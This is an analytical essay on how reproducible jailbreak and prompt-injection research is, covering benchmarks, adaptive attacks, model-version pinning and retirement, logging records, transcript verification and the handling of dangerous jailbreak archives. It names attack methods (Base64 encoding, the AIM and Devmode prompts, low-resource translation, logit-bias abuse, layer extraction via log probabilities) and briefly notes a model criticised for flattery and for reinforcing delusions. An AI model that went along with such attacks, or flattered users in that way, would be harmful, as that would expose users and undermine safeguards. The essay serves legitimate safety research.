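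Three of the five larger models also gave fewer unsafe replies under attack. Maple and colleagues can't yet tell whether the models recognised and refused the jailbreaks, failed to understand disguised requests, or gave replies that the judge misclassified. If a model resists an encoded request only because it can't decode it, a more capable successor could be easier to attack.

The benchmark uses 12 attacks from published research, practitioners' reports and community submissions, with at least one from each of eight categories. The reported results cover only 11 because the judge could not handle one properly. MLCommons keeps the selection secret so that developers can't train their models to pass the test. This doesn't remove the bias against older methods, because developers may already have trained their models on the published attacks.

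Before the main test, the team tried different configurations of each attack on about 15 separate requests and kept those that worked best. This makes it less likely that the reconstructed attacks were unfairly weak. Some attacks still fell short of their published success rates. Maple and colleagues offer several reasons, including different definitions of success, newer models that may be less susceptible, and attacks that transfer poorly from the models they were built on.

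For each run, MLCommons records the model identifiers, settings, prompt templates, software versions and dates. It excluded closed services partly because their terms may forbid adversarial testing and partly to control who keeps its prompts. But the team apparently accessed the open-weight models through a hosting company, Together AI, and it lost two of its ten selected models when the company changed its offering.

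The benchmark's releases can't yet be compared with each other. The average gap fell from 19.8 points in version 0.5 to 7.57 points in version 1.0, but Maple and colleagues warn against reading this as a large improvement in safety because the models, requests, attacks and judge all changed. The three smaller models in the new release had an average gap of about 21 points, so the choice of models may explain much of the fall. Keeping a few models and attacks the same in every release, and judging the old and new replies together, would make the releases comparable.

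The judge is another weak point. On 859 replies with human labels, it missed 16.4% of the unsafe replies and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. If it made errors at these rates throughout the benchmark, even a perfectly safe model would appear unsafe 37.9% of the time, twice the overall rate reported under attack. Correcting the reported rate for these errors would give an impossible −42%. The judge must therefore have wrongly flagged a far smaller share of safe replies in the main test, probably because many were plain refusals that are easy to recognise. The published error rates can't be used to correct the results.

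MLCommons also grades each model by dividing its rate of unsafe replies by that of a fixed reference model. Maple and colleagues expect this to remove some of the error that all models share, but division doesn't cancel false alarms, because they add to a rate instead of multiplying it. Suppose one model's true rate is 2% and another's is 8%, and the judge catches 84% of unsafe replies and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. The measured rates would be about 11.5% and 15.9%, so the second model would look 1.4 times as unsafe as the first when it is four times as unsafe.

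### Fixed tests and attackers who adapt

The MLCommons benchmark doesn't let attacks adapt to a model's replies. This makes the comparison between models fairer, but a real attacker whose prompt fails can change it and try again. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) calls an attack static if it uses fixed templates and never observes the defence, and adaptive if it revises its prompts in response to results. On the same tasks, adaptive attacks had success rates of up to 50.0% against the defences that had looked strongest against static attacks.

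Nasr and colleagues make the strongest case against fixed sets of attacks. They adapted their attacks to each of 12 published defences. Attack success rates were originally reported as near zero for most of these defences, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. Two of the defences are meant to stop prompt injection by marking trusted text or repeating the user's instructions. A benchmark's built-in attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these two, but an automated search that kept improving its prompts succeeded more than 95% of the time. In an online competition with over 500 participants, people found another 265 successful attacks on one and 178 on the other.

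Nasr and colleagues criticise the habit of testing defences with prompts that worked on earlier models. A defence can score very well by recognising those prompts, even if slightly changed versions would defeat it. Ranking defences by these scores may favour the one that has best learned the prompts.

Rando and colleagues, who include two of the same researchers, distinguish average from worst-case security. They accept that newer models may generally be harder to attack, but argue that worst-case security has barely improved and that most models still produce harmful replies under some attacks. An average can understate the danger because an attacker would presumably start with the most effective method. In the MLCommons results, 18.65% of replies under attack were unsafe overall, but the rate was 35.7% for role-play and template jailbreaks and below 15% for several other categories.

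One reply is that many attackers don't adapt. Someone who copies a jailbreak from Reddit and gives up when it fails poses a real risk, and a fixed set of known attacks measures that risk quite well. In Chouldechova and colleagues' terms, fixed and adaptive tests have different threat models and estimate different probabilities. A low score on the fixed test suggests that copied prompts rarely work, but it is very weak evidence that a determined attacker would fail.

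Another reply is that adaptive tests are hard to compare. Nasr and colleagues chose the attack they thought most likely to defeat each defence and used different benchmarks for different defences, and they acknowledge that their results don't rank them. An adaptive success rate also depends on the attackers' skill and persistence, so a weak defence can look strong if its testers give up early.

Rando and colleagues agree that companies can protect users by surrounding a model with several safeguards, even if no single one is reliable, but object that outsiders cannot rigorously test complicated and secretive systems. They also recommend that papers state whether their goal is to expose a real vulnerability or to advance scientific understanding. This is their response to the argument that the field only looks stuck because it has moved from toy problems to real ones. For advancing scientific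 understanding, they recommend narrow, precisely defined problems. Earlier research on image classifiers, for example, often allowed an attacker to change each pixel by at most 8/255 of its range. A jailbreak test might similarly restrict the attacker to adding a prefix of fixed length.

Such a test would apply the same adaptive procedure to every target, with the same attacking model and budget, but the procedure would write new prompts for each target. This seems the best compromise for comparing targets over time.

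The procedure would still become outdated. If testers keep the original attacking model for years, it will eventually be much weaker than the models real attackers use. If they replace it, the newer model may raise the success rate, as may have happened in Young's TEMPEST replication. Testers could measure this effect by running both attackers on the same targets for a while. If the old attacker scores 35% and the new one 60% in the same week, the 25-point difference should be attributed to the change of attacker.

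## Does pinning a model version solve the problem?

Providers let API customers pin a snapshot, which makes an old attack easier to repeat because it prevents the largest cause of change, a new set of weights. The filters, account checks and serving software can still change, and providers withdraw many recent snapshots little more than a year after releasing them.

### What providers promise to keep fixed

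Anthropic makes the clearest promise, which is that it won't update the weights or configuration of an existing model ID and will give any updated version a new ID. In 2025, Anthropic's *All models* also stated that snapshots with the same date were identical on every cloud platform. But in August 2025, misconfigured servers sent corrupted output to customers who had pinned Opus 4.1, though nobody had retrained the model.

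OpenAI has announced several changes to models that kept their names. In February 2026 it made GPT-5.2 run about 40% faster and said the weights were unchanged. In March it fixed a small bug in how GPT-5.4 processed images. In September it fixed a worse image-processing bug in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, three days after releasing them, and advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations. A jailbreak that hides its request in an image could have started or stopped working that day. That would be drift, because OpenAI made the change to improve ordinary image tasks.

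Google offers stable model names alongside its "latest" aliases. In 2025 its developer pages described stable Gemini models as ones that usually don't change, which is a weaker promise than Anthropic's.

Even if the snapshot is the same, a later tester may be unable to send the same request. OpenAI's API has two fields that were meant to help with replication. Callers can set a seed to ask the service to try to sample the same way each time, but this never guaranteed identical replies. The system fingerprint identifies the backend configuration, so callers can tell when it has changed. In November 2026 OpenAI's *Create chat completion* still listed both fields but marked them as deprecated. GPT-6 Astra doesn't accept a custom temperature, so callers can't request greedy decoding, and it doesn't return log probabilities, so they can't monitor it by tracking those.

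According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the API version dated 21 October 2026 rejects the temperature setting for every model, while earlier versions reject it only for Mythos Preview and for Claude 4.7 and later models. A researcher who wants to repeat a test of Opus 4.6 at temperature 0 therefore has to pin an earlier API version as well as the model.

An attack can also depend on a service that the provider shuts down before it retires the model. Nasr, Rando and colleagues extracted training data through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Since May 2026, OpenAI has refused fine-tuning jobs from organisations that had never run one, and from 6 January 2027 no customer will be able to start one. Those organisations could not re-run the attack today, even against a model that OpenAI still serves.

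People who use ChatGPT or the Claude app usually can't pin a model version. The nearest substitute in OpenAI's API is "chat-latest". OpenAI calls it a snapshot, but it works as an alias, and OpenAI announced new versions of it on 28 May, 24 June, 6 August, 7 October and 24 November 2026. In June it pointed to ChatGPT's current Instant model, and from August it pointed to the latest model for Plus and Pro subscribers. Testing the alias also doesn't cover the website's system prompt and filters. Kirgis and colleagues found large differences between GPT-4o on the website and GPT-4o through the API.

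### How long access lasts

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model and at least three for specialised variants, such as those made for chat or coding. It may retire previews after about two weeks. It may shorten any of these periods if safety or compliance concerns require it. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice for any publicly released model.

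The table counts each snapshot's life from the date in its name, or from its release if the name has no date.

| Snapshot | Start | Approximate notice | End of access | Life in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 6 August 2024 | 3 months | 14 January 2027 | 29 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | 3 months | 14 January 2027 | 21 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 6 months | 11 December 2026 | 16 |
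| GPT-5.1 | 13 November 2025 | 6 months | 1 April 2027 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 3 | 29 February 2024 | 6 months | 5 January 2026 | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 19 February 2025 | 4 months | 19 February 2026 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 14 May 2025 | 2 months | 15 June 2026 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | 2 months | 5 August 2026 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | 2 months | 30 November 2026 | 14 |

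OpenAI announced the retirement of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 with only half the notice that its policy seems to require, and it has given no reason. Fang and colleagues tested most of their rebuilt jailbreak attacks on GPT-4o, and the retirement will probably make most of those tests impossible to repeat from January 2027.

Anthropic tells customers the earliest date on which it might retire each active model, usually a year after release. Early in 2026 it gave 5 August 2026 as the earliest date for Opus 4.1, and it retired the model that day. A model can be retired before a paper about attacking it is published. If researchers attack a model six months after its release and their paper appears nine months later, but the model lasts only 14 months, no reader can replay the attack through the ordinary API.

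Access to a pinned model can get worse before the model is retired. Early in 2026 Anthropic closed deprecated models to new customers and warned that they were likely to be less reliable than active ones. Under that restriction, a replicator without an existing account could have lost access to the target two months before its retirement. By November Anthropic had removed both the restriction and the warning from its documentation. OpenAI's API can return a model's shutdown date, which is worth checking before choosing a target.

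### Do pinned models stay the same?

The two best pieces of evidence seem to conflict. In 2024, Chu and colleagues saw attack success fluctuate slightly on the same snapshots, including declines for two attacks on GPT-4. They suspected that OpenAI was making minor updates. In 2025, Chauvin and colleagues detected no changes on 19 OpenAI endpoints.

Chance could account for much of the fluctuation in 2024. Each fortnightly round used 160 questions. If an attack succeeds on about half of them and the results are independent, two rounds on an unchanged model must differ by about 11 percentage points for the gap to be significant at the 5% level. Following 12 attacks through 15 rounds also gives 168 comparisons between consecutive rounds, and about eight of those would pass the 5% threshold by chance.

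This calculation probably overstates the noise, because Chu and colleagues reused the same questions and took the model's most likely reply instead of a random one. The judge adds some noise, since it disagreed with human labels on about 5% of replies. The judge was GPT-4, so an unannounced change to GPT-4 could have altered the scores for both models.

A new filter could explain the declines on GPT-4 without any change to the snapshot. The two attacks that weakened were Base64, which encodes the request, and Devmode v2, a popular hand-written prompt. Both use recognisable text that a filter could be trained to block. Logprob tracking would not detect such a filter.

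The studies also cover different periods and mostly different models. Between 2024 and 2025, OpenAI may have become stricter about keeping its snapshots fixed, or it may never have changed them.

OpenAI may still make large changes, even though none were detected in 2025. Monitoring across the 19 endpoints totalled 6.9 years. If large changes occur independently at a constant rate of λ per endpoint per year, the probability of seeing none is e^(−6.9λ). This falls to 5% when λ is 0.43, so the data are compatible with one large change per endpoint about every 2.3 years. Smaller changes could be more frequent. A provider could also recognise the monitoring requests and answer them consistently, although Chauvin and colleagues argue that getting caught doing so would damage its reputation more than an undisclosed update would.

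On Microsoft's Azure, Chauvin and colleagues flagged two changes on four endpoints in 1.6 years of monitoring, one of them on GPT-4o. If Azure and OpenAI changed their endpoints equally often, both changes would have fallen on Azure only about 4% of the time. This hints that the choice of host matters, but two events are very few, and comparing ten providers will usually turn up some striking contrast by chance. The GPT-4o endpoint was also named just "gpt-4o", with no date, so Azure may have moved an alias to a newer snapshot rather than changed a pinned version.

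OpenAI probably doesn't change the weights of its dated snapshots. A researcher could test the filter explanation by tracking log probabilities and running a fixed set of jailbreaks on the same dated snapshot every week. If the jailbreaks began to fail while the log probabilities stayed the same, the most likely cause would be a change outside the model. GPT-4.1 returns log probabilities, so it would suit this test, but only until January.

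### When a provider withdraws a model

In March 2023 OpenAI gave three days' notice that it would withdraw its Codex models, which generate computer code. Researchers protested, and Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that about a hundred papers had relied on the models. OpenAI then agreed to keep Codex available through its programme for researchers. Notice periods are much longer now, but the episode shows that a provider can keep a model running for researchers after closing it to everyone else.

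A retirement in February 2026 had no such exception. VentureBeat's headline, *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026*, is slightly misleading, because OpenAI withdrew only "chatgpt-4o-latest", the alias for ChatGPT's own version of GPT-4o. The dated API snapshots stayed available for almost another year, but they were different versions of the model. OpenAI offered no dated snapshot of the ChatGPT version, so anyone who had found a jailbreak on "chatgpt-4o-latest" could no longer replay it on that version.

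Anthropic acknowledges that retiring a model cuts off researchers who need it for ongoing or comparative studies. In November 2025 it committed to preserving the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. It also hopes to make past models publicly available again at some point, but gives no date.

Preserving old weights keeps replication possible in principle. If a dispute arose over an attack on Opus 4.1, Anthropic could load the weights, send the saved prompts and publish the replies. But the commitment gives outsiders no right to ask for this, and they would have to trust the company to test its own product.

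To repeat an attack as customers could have carried it out in 2025, Anthropic would also need the filters, system prompts and serving software from that time. If it ran the old weights behind 2030 filters, a failed replay would be very weak evidence against the original claim.

### Other ways to keep an old target

OpenAI says that some developers may be able to keep using a model after its shutdown date by buying dedicated capacity. They have to arrange this with the sales team, which suits a large company better than a university laboratory. If the dedicated servers handle no other customers' requests, the researcher also controls the batches, which would remove one source of variation when replicating an attack.

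A model may also remain available on another company's platform. Amazon Bedrock and the Google-managed version of Google Cloud's service set their own retirement dates for Anthropic's models. A replicator should check there if Anthropic's API no longer offers the model, but the platform may have different filters and serving software.

Providers could load each retired model for one week every six months instead of keeping it available permanently. Anthropic says it retires models to free capacity for new ones, so keeping an old model available mainly ties up hardware, and this schedule would use that hardware for about 4% of the year. Researchers could save their prompts and replay them all in that week, though a method that needs many rounds of adaptation might not finish in time.

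Open-weight models avoid retirement altogether, but an attack's success on one can poorly predict its success on a hosted model. In the main results of Chu and colleagues, a popular hand-written prompt called AIM succeeded on 99% of questions on Vicuna, the small open-weight model, and 62% on GPT-4. Translating the questions into Zulu succeeded on only 18% on Vicuna but 76% on GPT-4. A researcher who used Vicuna as a stand-in for GPT-4 would have ranked the two attacks in the wrong order.

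Chu and colleagues attribute the success of such disguised requests on GPT-4 to its greater ability, since a model has to understand Zulu to answer a harmful question in it. A small open-weight model is therefore an especially poor substitute when testing attacks that depend on what the target can understand. Open-weight copies are much better for checking whether an attack's code works as described, or whether a new method beats an old one on the same fixed model. Researchers can also add a fixed filter. OpenAI, for instance, has released gpt-oss-safeguard, a set of safety models built on its open-weight gpt-oss. The combined system would be structured like a hosted service, though it would not be the same system as ChatGPT.

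A pinned model can still give different replies to the same prompt. Deterministic serving with batch-invariant kernels would make the replies identical, so a second team could check a published reply word for word. The slowdown of about 60% in the Thinking Machines test would be large for an entire service, but if only 1% of requests went to a research endpoint that used these kernels, total computing time would rise by roughly 0.6%.

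A single deterministic reply doesn't give a success rate, however. To estimate one, the researcher would need to send the prompt with, say, 100 different seeds, and the second team could then reproduce all 100 replies. This requires a provider that supports seeds and lets the caller choose the temperature, but both OpenAI and Anthropic have been withdrawing such controls.

### The case against long pins

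Pinning a model version helps researchers repeat experiments, but it also preserves the model's weaknesses. A provider that promises never to update a snapshot's weights can't train out a newly discovered weakness. It has to leave the weakness in place, block the attack with a filter or retire the model early. For example, after OpenAI moved the GPT-3.5 alias to a more resistant snapshot in February 2024, an attacker could still request the June 2023 snapshot by name.

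Some weaknesses appear in ordinary conversation. VentureBeat reports on a campaign by users to save GPT-4o and on a critic who argued that the model was prone to flattery and to reinforcing delusions. He saw the campaign as a sign of the problem, because the model had become so good at pleasing people that they resisted its retirement. Keeping GPT-4o available to everyone so that researchers could study these traits would also keep exposing its users to them.

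The danger of keeping an old model online depends on what it can do. A jailbroken GPT-3.5 offers an attacker little that current open-weight models don't, so leaving it online for another five years would probably cause little extra harm. The argument for early retirement is much stronger for a model that can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI's exception for safety concerns allows early retirement, but it also means the models with the most serious weaknesses could be withdrawn with the least notice, before anyone has checked the reports about them.

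Restricted access would address most of these objections. Anthropic and OpenAI already relax some safeguards for vetted customers, and they could similarly give vetted researchers access to retired snapshots. But the provider would then choose who may check claims about its own products. An independent body could choose instead, though providers might be reluctant to let one decide who can use a dangerous model.

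Most people don't use old snapshots, which is a problem with pinning that longer access would not solve. In tests by Fang and colleagues, TAP usually worked on GPT-4o but never on GPT-5.1, so a current ChatGPT user would learn almost nothing about their own risk from even a perfect replication on GPT-4o. A replicator who can still reach the original snapshot should therefore test both it and the current service in the same week, with the same prompts and judge, and report the two success rates separately.

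## What records let others check an attack later?

Researchers who attack a model can save records that let a later reader apply a better judge, recount the successes and see how many attempts failed, even after the provider has retired the model and the attack can't be rerun. Much of this information exists only while the test is running, so a team that doesn't save it then usually can't recover it.

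Official guidance on such records is new and doesn't cover jailbreaks directly. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a first draft of voluntary US guidelines, AI 800-2, open for comment until the end of March. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), published in July by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, built on that draft. The network has ten members, including the US, the UK and the EU. Its document excludes adversarial testing of safeguards, but the logging advice also suits jailbreak tests. It advises evaluators to keep full logs of both the tested model and the judge, along with the model version, provider, settings and exact version of the test code. Evertz and colleagues, who found that most security papers didn't properly identify their models, also ask for the access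 method and date.

### One record, field by field

The table shows a completed record for an invented, harmless test. The system prompt forbids the model from naming a colour, the user asks about the sky, and any reply that names a colour counts as a success.

| Field | Example | What a later reader can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the run | Final test, with the protocol written beforehand | Whether this was a trial run or the reported result |
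| Model requested and returned | "model-a" requested, "model-a-2026-09-14" returned each time | Which model answered, and whether the name was an alias |
| Access route | Provider's own API, with its version number, no relay | Whether a different host or client could explain a different result |
| Account | Standard tier, 14 months old, no warnings so far | Whether the tester faced unusually loose or strict safeguards |
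| Times | Every request in UTC, from 10:02:11 to 10:04:37 on 20 November 2026 | Which announced updates came before or after the test |
| Request identifiers | Five codes from the provider's responses | Whether the provider's logs match |
| Full input | System prompt: "Never name a colour." User: "What colour is a clear sky at noon?" | Whether the same prompt still works |
| Settings | Temperature 1.0, at most 200 output tokens, no streaming, no fallback | Whether a replay sends the same request |
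| Every raw reply | "I can't name colours." "Blue." "The same colour as the sea." "Light blue." One empty reply | Whether another judge would agree |
| Stop reasons and errors | Four normal endings, one block by a filter | Whether the model or a filter refused |
| Judge | Program that searches for colour words, version 1.0, with verdicts 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 | Whether a different judge could explain a different rate |
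| Counting rule | Successes divided by all attempts, so 2 of 5 | Whether two published rates measure the same thing |
| Stopping rule | Five attempts, chosen beforehand | Whether the team stopped at a lucky moment |
| Earlier attempts | Two other wordings, three tries each, all saved | How much searching came before the result |
| Test code | Identifier of the exact version | Whether a bug affected the result |

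A team has little reason to save only the replies from successful attacks, because 10,000 replies of 1,000 tokens each would take up roughly 40 megabytes, at about four characters per token.

Exact model names can resolve apparent contradictions between papers. Chu and colleagues found that AIM, a hand-written prompt, worked on 62% of questions on GPT-4. In *JailbreakBench*, Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) tried AIM on GPT-4 with 100 harmful requests, and none succeeded. Both results may well be right, because the first study used an alias that pointed to the June 2023 snapshot, while the second used the January 2024 preview. Chao and colleagues think OpenAI had probably blocked the prompt because it was so popular.

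For an open-weight model, the record should name the company that hosted it or, if the researchers ran it themselves, the exact version of the files. Zhou and colleagues cite an audit of Llama models from mid-2024 in which the output from 11 of 31 hosted endpoints didn't match the output from Meta's reference weights. The files can also change. Evertz and colleagues give the example of Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini, which received a major update under the same name, although Microsoft published results for both versions.

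The recorded settings should include any special API features the attack needed. *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, 2025) mentions two earlier attacks that used OpenAI's logit bias, a setting that raises or lowers the scores of chosen tokens. OpenAI changed the setting so that it no longer affected the log probabilities callers receive, and both attacks stopped working on its models. If a record of those attacks contained only the prompts, a replicator could easily attribute their failure to better safety training.

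The stopping rule matters because a team that stops at its first success tends to overstate the success rate. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the team reports one success in N attempts. The average reported rate is then

E(1/N) = p × ln(1/p) / (1 − p)

If the true rate is 10%, the average reported rate is about 26%. A reader with complete logs for many requests can remove most of this bias by dividing total successes by total attempts.

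Records of earlier attempts show how much work an attack took to develop. Chao and colleagues report that LAA needed an average of only two queries per request on Vicuna and 25 on Llama 2. These figures leave out the queries LAA's inventors used to develop the template and find a good starting string. They are accurate for an attacker who copies the finished template, but they are little help in estimating how hard it would be to develop a new one after a fix.

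The network advises evaluators to label each run as debugging, development or final, and to keep notes on the settings they discarded. It also warns against tuning a test on the same items that produce the final result, which it considers one of the most common and consequential mistakes. As a starting point, it suggests using 70–80% of the items for tuning and 20–30% for the final test. A jailbreak team with 100 harmful requests would then have at most 30 for measuring the success rate it publishes. Fifteen successes out of 30 would give a 95% interval of about 33% to 67%, so the team would probably need more requests.

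Saving the results of a harmless probe of the service on the day of the attack would also help. If the API returns log probabilities, the team can send the letter "x" ten times and store the results, which would cost well under a cent at GPT-4.1's prices. A single letter is enough, since Chauvin and colleagues found that longer prompts improved detection by only about one percentage point. If a replay fails a year later, a reader could repeat the probe and compare the new results with the saved ones.

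Zhou and colleagues describe LLMmap, which works on services that return only text. It identifies the model behind an application from its answers to eight queries, and it told 42 model versions apart with over 95% accuracy. If the team that ran an attack saved those eight answers, a later reader could check whether they fit the model named in the team's paper.

### Judging and counting again

The success rate for the five replies about the sky depends on how they are counted. The program counted two successes in five attempts, or 40%. Leaving out the blocked request gives two in four, or 50%. A human judge might decide that "the same colour as the sea" reveals the answer, which makes three in five, or 60%. If the team counts requests that succeeded at least once, the rate is 100%. A reader who has the replies can calculate all of these rates and choose the one that matches another study's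 method.

Results for individual attempts also let others make estimates that they can't make from a single published average. In a NIST report, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) use models that estimate how difficult each test item is and how much each source of variation contributes to the results.

JailbreakBench, a project by Chao and colleagues, includes a public archive of jailbreaks. They started it partly because many researchers withheld their prompts and public collections had gone offline. Each entry contains the harmful request, the attack prompt, the model's reply and the judge's verdict. The archive also stores the attack's settings and overall success rate. Within two months of the preliminary release, other researchers were using the saved jailbreaks in their own work.

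The archive's format is less complete than the record in the table. In Chao and colleagues' sample entry, PAIR makes 30 queries to Vicuna and finds a jailbreak after five. The entry includes only one prompt and one reply, so a reader can check that the attack worked but can't examine the other queries. It also has no field for the time of the request or the reason the reply ended. These omissions hardly matter for an open-weight model like Vicuna, but for GPT-4 they could make a later failure to reproduce the attack much harder to explain.

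Another weakness is that the benchmark cuts replies off after 150 tokens by default, or roughly 110 words. As with the Scots Gaelic jailbreak, a later judge may be unable to tell whether the rest of the reply would have been dangerous or empty.

Chao and colleagues chose Llama 3 70B as the judge because GPT-4 was expensive and OpenAI could change it. Llama agreed with the majority of three experts on 90.7% of 300 examples, and GPT-4 on 90.3%. However, their sample code appears to call a hosted copy of Llama, so a reader who wants exactly the same judge should run the weights privately.

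Andriushchenko and colleagues released their code, logs and saved jailbreaks in the JailbreakBench format. Their main table lists a 100% success rate on Claude 2.1, as scored by a GPT-4 judge, but they estimate in a footnote that around 20% of the judge's positive verdicts on this model were false. This suggests a true rate nearer 80%. Readers can use the logged replies to check that estimate or apply a newer judge without access to Claude 2.1.

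Some conferences also have a committee that tries out the code and data behind accepted papers. For an attack on a live service, the committee, whose members have no stake in the result, could provide a second measurement on a known date. This works only if the committee reports the success rate it obtained, rather than just confirming that the program runs.

However complete the archive is, it can't show that an attack still works today.

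### Is the transcript genuine?

A saved transcript is an ordinary text file, so a dishonest researcher could make one up. Honest researchers can also mislabel a run or confuse two models, and an operator may want better evidence before it spends money on a fix. Several methods can help, but they establish different things:

| Method | What it establishes | Who has to cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| Hash commitment | The file existed by a certain date and hasn't changed since | Nobody |
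| Same-day replay | The prompts also worked for someone else | A second team |
| Notarised web session | The provider's server sent this reply | A notary |
| Provider confirmation | The transcript matches the provider's own records | The provider |
| TOPLOC | The stated model and prompt produced the reply | The provider, and a verifier who can run the model |
| zkLLM | A particular set of weights produced the reply | The provider |
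| Hardware attestation | The stated software ran on genuine hardware | The provider |

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short code, and changing even one character of the file produces a completely different code. On the day of the test, the team publishes

c = H(r, s)

where r is the record, s is a long random number and H is the hash function. When the team later releases r and s, anyone can recalculate c and check that it matches. Without the random number, an outsider could hash likely prompts one after another until a code matched.

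A hash commitment published before the operator changes the service can show that the team already had the prompt. It doesn't prove what the model did, because the team can also hash a forged transcript. If the team also publishes a hash of its protocol before the test, it can't secretly change the counting rule after seeing the results.

A notarised web session provides evidence that a reply came from the provider's server. On a normal encrypted connection, the researcher and the server share the same keys, so the researcher could have written both sides of a saved conversation. In a notarised session, a third party called the notary holds part of the researcher's key while the connection is open, so the researcher can't forge the server's replies. The notary then signs a commitment to the conversation, and the researcher can later reveal selected parts of it. The provider doesn't have to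 do anything. But the signature doesn't identify which model wrote the reply, and it is worthless if the notary and the researcher worked together.

Some claims are almost impossible to check without the provider's help. Zhou and colleagues describe a 2024 attack that used log probabilities to recover one layer of some OpenAI production models for less than $20. A transcript can show how the researchers calculated the layer, but only OpenAI can compare the result with the real values. The attack is also hard to repeat because providers later restricted the API features it relied on.

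With jailbreaks, a provider can use the request identifiers to look up the original requests for as long as it keeps its logs. It can also say which filters were active and whether it altered the prompt, which outsiders usually can't determine. But the provider has an interest in the answer, so its confirmation of an embarrassing result is strong evidence, while a denial or a refusal to comment is much harder to interpret.

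TOPLOC and zkLLM are designed for customers who don't want to rely on the provider's word. With TOPLOC, the provider stores compact fingerprints of the model's internal activations alongside the reply. A verifier runs the same text through the model and compares the fingerprints. The comparison tolerates small rounding differences from batching, but detects a different model, an altered prompt or lower numerical precision. For a closed model such as Claude, the verifier would presumably have to be an auditor with access to the weights.

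With zkLLM, the provider proves mathematically that it ran the model correctly, without revealing the weights. Zhou and colleagues report that this works for models with up to 13 billion parameters and takes less than 15 minutes per proof. At 15 minutes each, proving 1,000 replies one after another would take about ten days. Neither method would show which filters had checked the reply, unless the provider included the filters in the verified computation.

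Hardware attestation, in which a secure chip certifies which software is running, might cover the service's filters and router as well as the model. On NVIDIA's Hopper chips, the secure mode slows most language-model requests by less than 7%, according to Zhou and colleagues. They also mention that Apple's Private Cloud Compute combines attestation with published copies of its software, so attestation is practical for at least some commercial services.

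For now, few researchers can use these stronger methods. Zhou and colleagues survey ten cryptographic or hardware protections against providers, and customers can't adopt any of them without the provider's help. They also compare seven groups of standards and laws, including the EU AI Act, and find none that requires providers to let customers verify which model processed a request. A same-day replay by a second team is probably the best option for most jailbreak papers, because it makes forgery less likely and tests whether the attack works for someone else.

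### Archives that contain dangerous material

A complete archive of successful jailbreaks contains working prompts and harmful answers. Chao and colleagues published theirs after sharing it with leading AI companies. They argued that most attack code was already public, that search engines could find most of the information requested, and that developers could use the prompts to train safer models. Peng and colleagues' results support the argument about training, since they needed only a few examples of an attack to train a much better filter. But the argument about search engines may not hold for a model that can find new software flaws, because its replies may contain information that nobody could have looked up.

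Redacting replies reduces the danger, but a careful team would remove the technical details that a judge often needs to decide whether a reply would help anyone. Removing the prompts instead prevents replays but still lets others judge the replies. This is better when the prompt works for almost any harmful request and the replies contain little that is new.

Readers of a redacted archive may also wonder whether the team changed anything else. The team can hash each prompt and reply separately, each with its own random number, and publish the full list of hashes on the day of the test. It can later show selected entries to a trusted checker, who can confirm that they match the published hashes without seeing the rest. If the checker chooses the entries at random, the team can't pick its most convincing ones.

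Controlled access keeps the archive intact but limits who can read it. It suits dangerous material in biology or cybersecurity because approved researchers can still judge the replies again and publish their verdicts. Someone, preferably independent of the provider, has to store the archive securely and review applications for years. The team can usually publish the times, model names, settings, stop reasons and verdicts openly, which is enough for anyone to recount the results.

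Some tests, such as the secret-key experiment by Evertz and colleagues, avoid most of the problem because a simple program can check whether a reply contains the key, and the replies are harmless to publish. The prompts may still need protection if attackers could adapt them for other purposes. Such a test also provides little evidence about filters for particular subjects, since a meaningless key contains nothing that a filter for biological weapons is designed to detect.

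Delaying publication gives the operator time to prepare a fix. It helps less with open-weight models, because the developer can't repair copies that people have already downloaded. It also doesn't help with old snapshots that the operator leaves available without a fix.

Researchers normally report an attack, wait for a fix and then publish. This order is safer for users but bad for replication, because a successful fix removes the target on which others could have confirmed the attack. A better order would be:

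1. Save the complete record and publish its hash.
2. Ask a second team, in confidence, to replay the prompts and re-run the method within a day or two.
3. Report the attack to the operator.
4. After the operator announces a fix, test the original prompts and the saved variants again.
5. Publish the paper and the harmless parts of the record, and restrict access to the rest.

Involving a second team before telling the operator lets more people know about an unfixed weakness and slightly delays the report. If people are already using the attack to cause harm, the first team should report it immediately and let the second team test while the operator works on a fix.

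The report to the operator can be much shorter than the archive. It should include the prompt, a complete reply, the times and request identifiers, the number of attempts and successes, and the harm the attack could cause. The team should also record when it sent the report, when the operator replied and when it ran each later test, to help date any fix. An agreed deadline, such as the 90 days in the training-data extraction case, lets the team publish even if the operator never answers.
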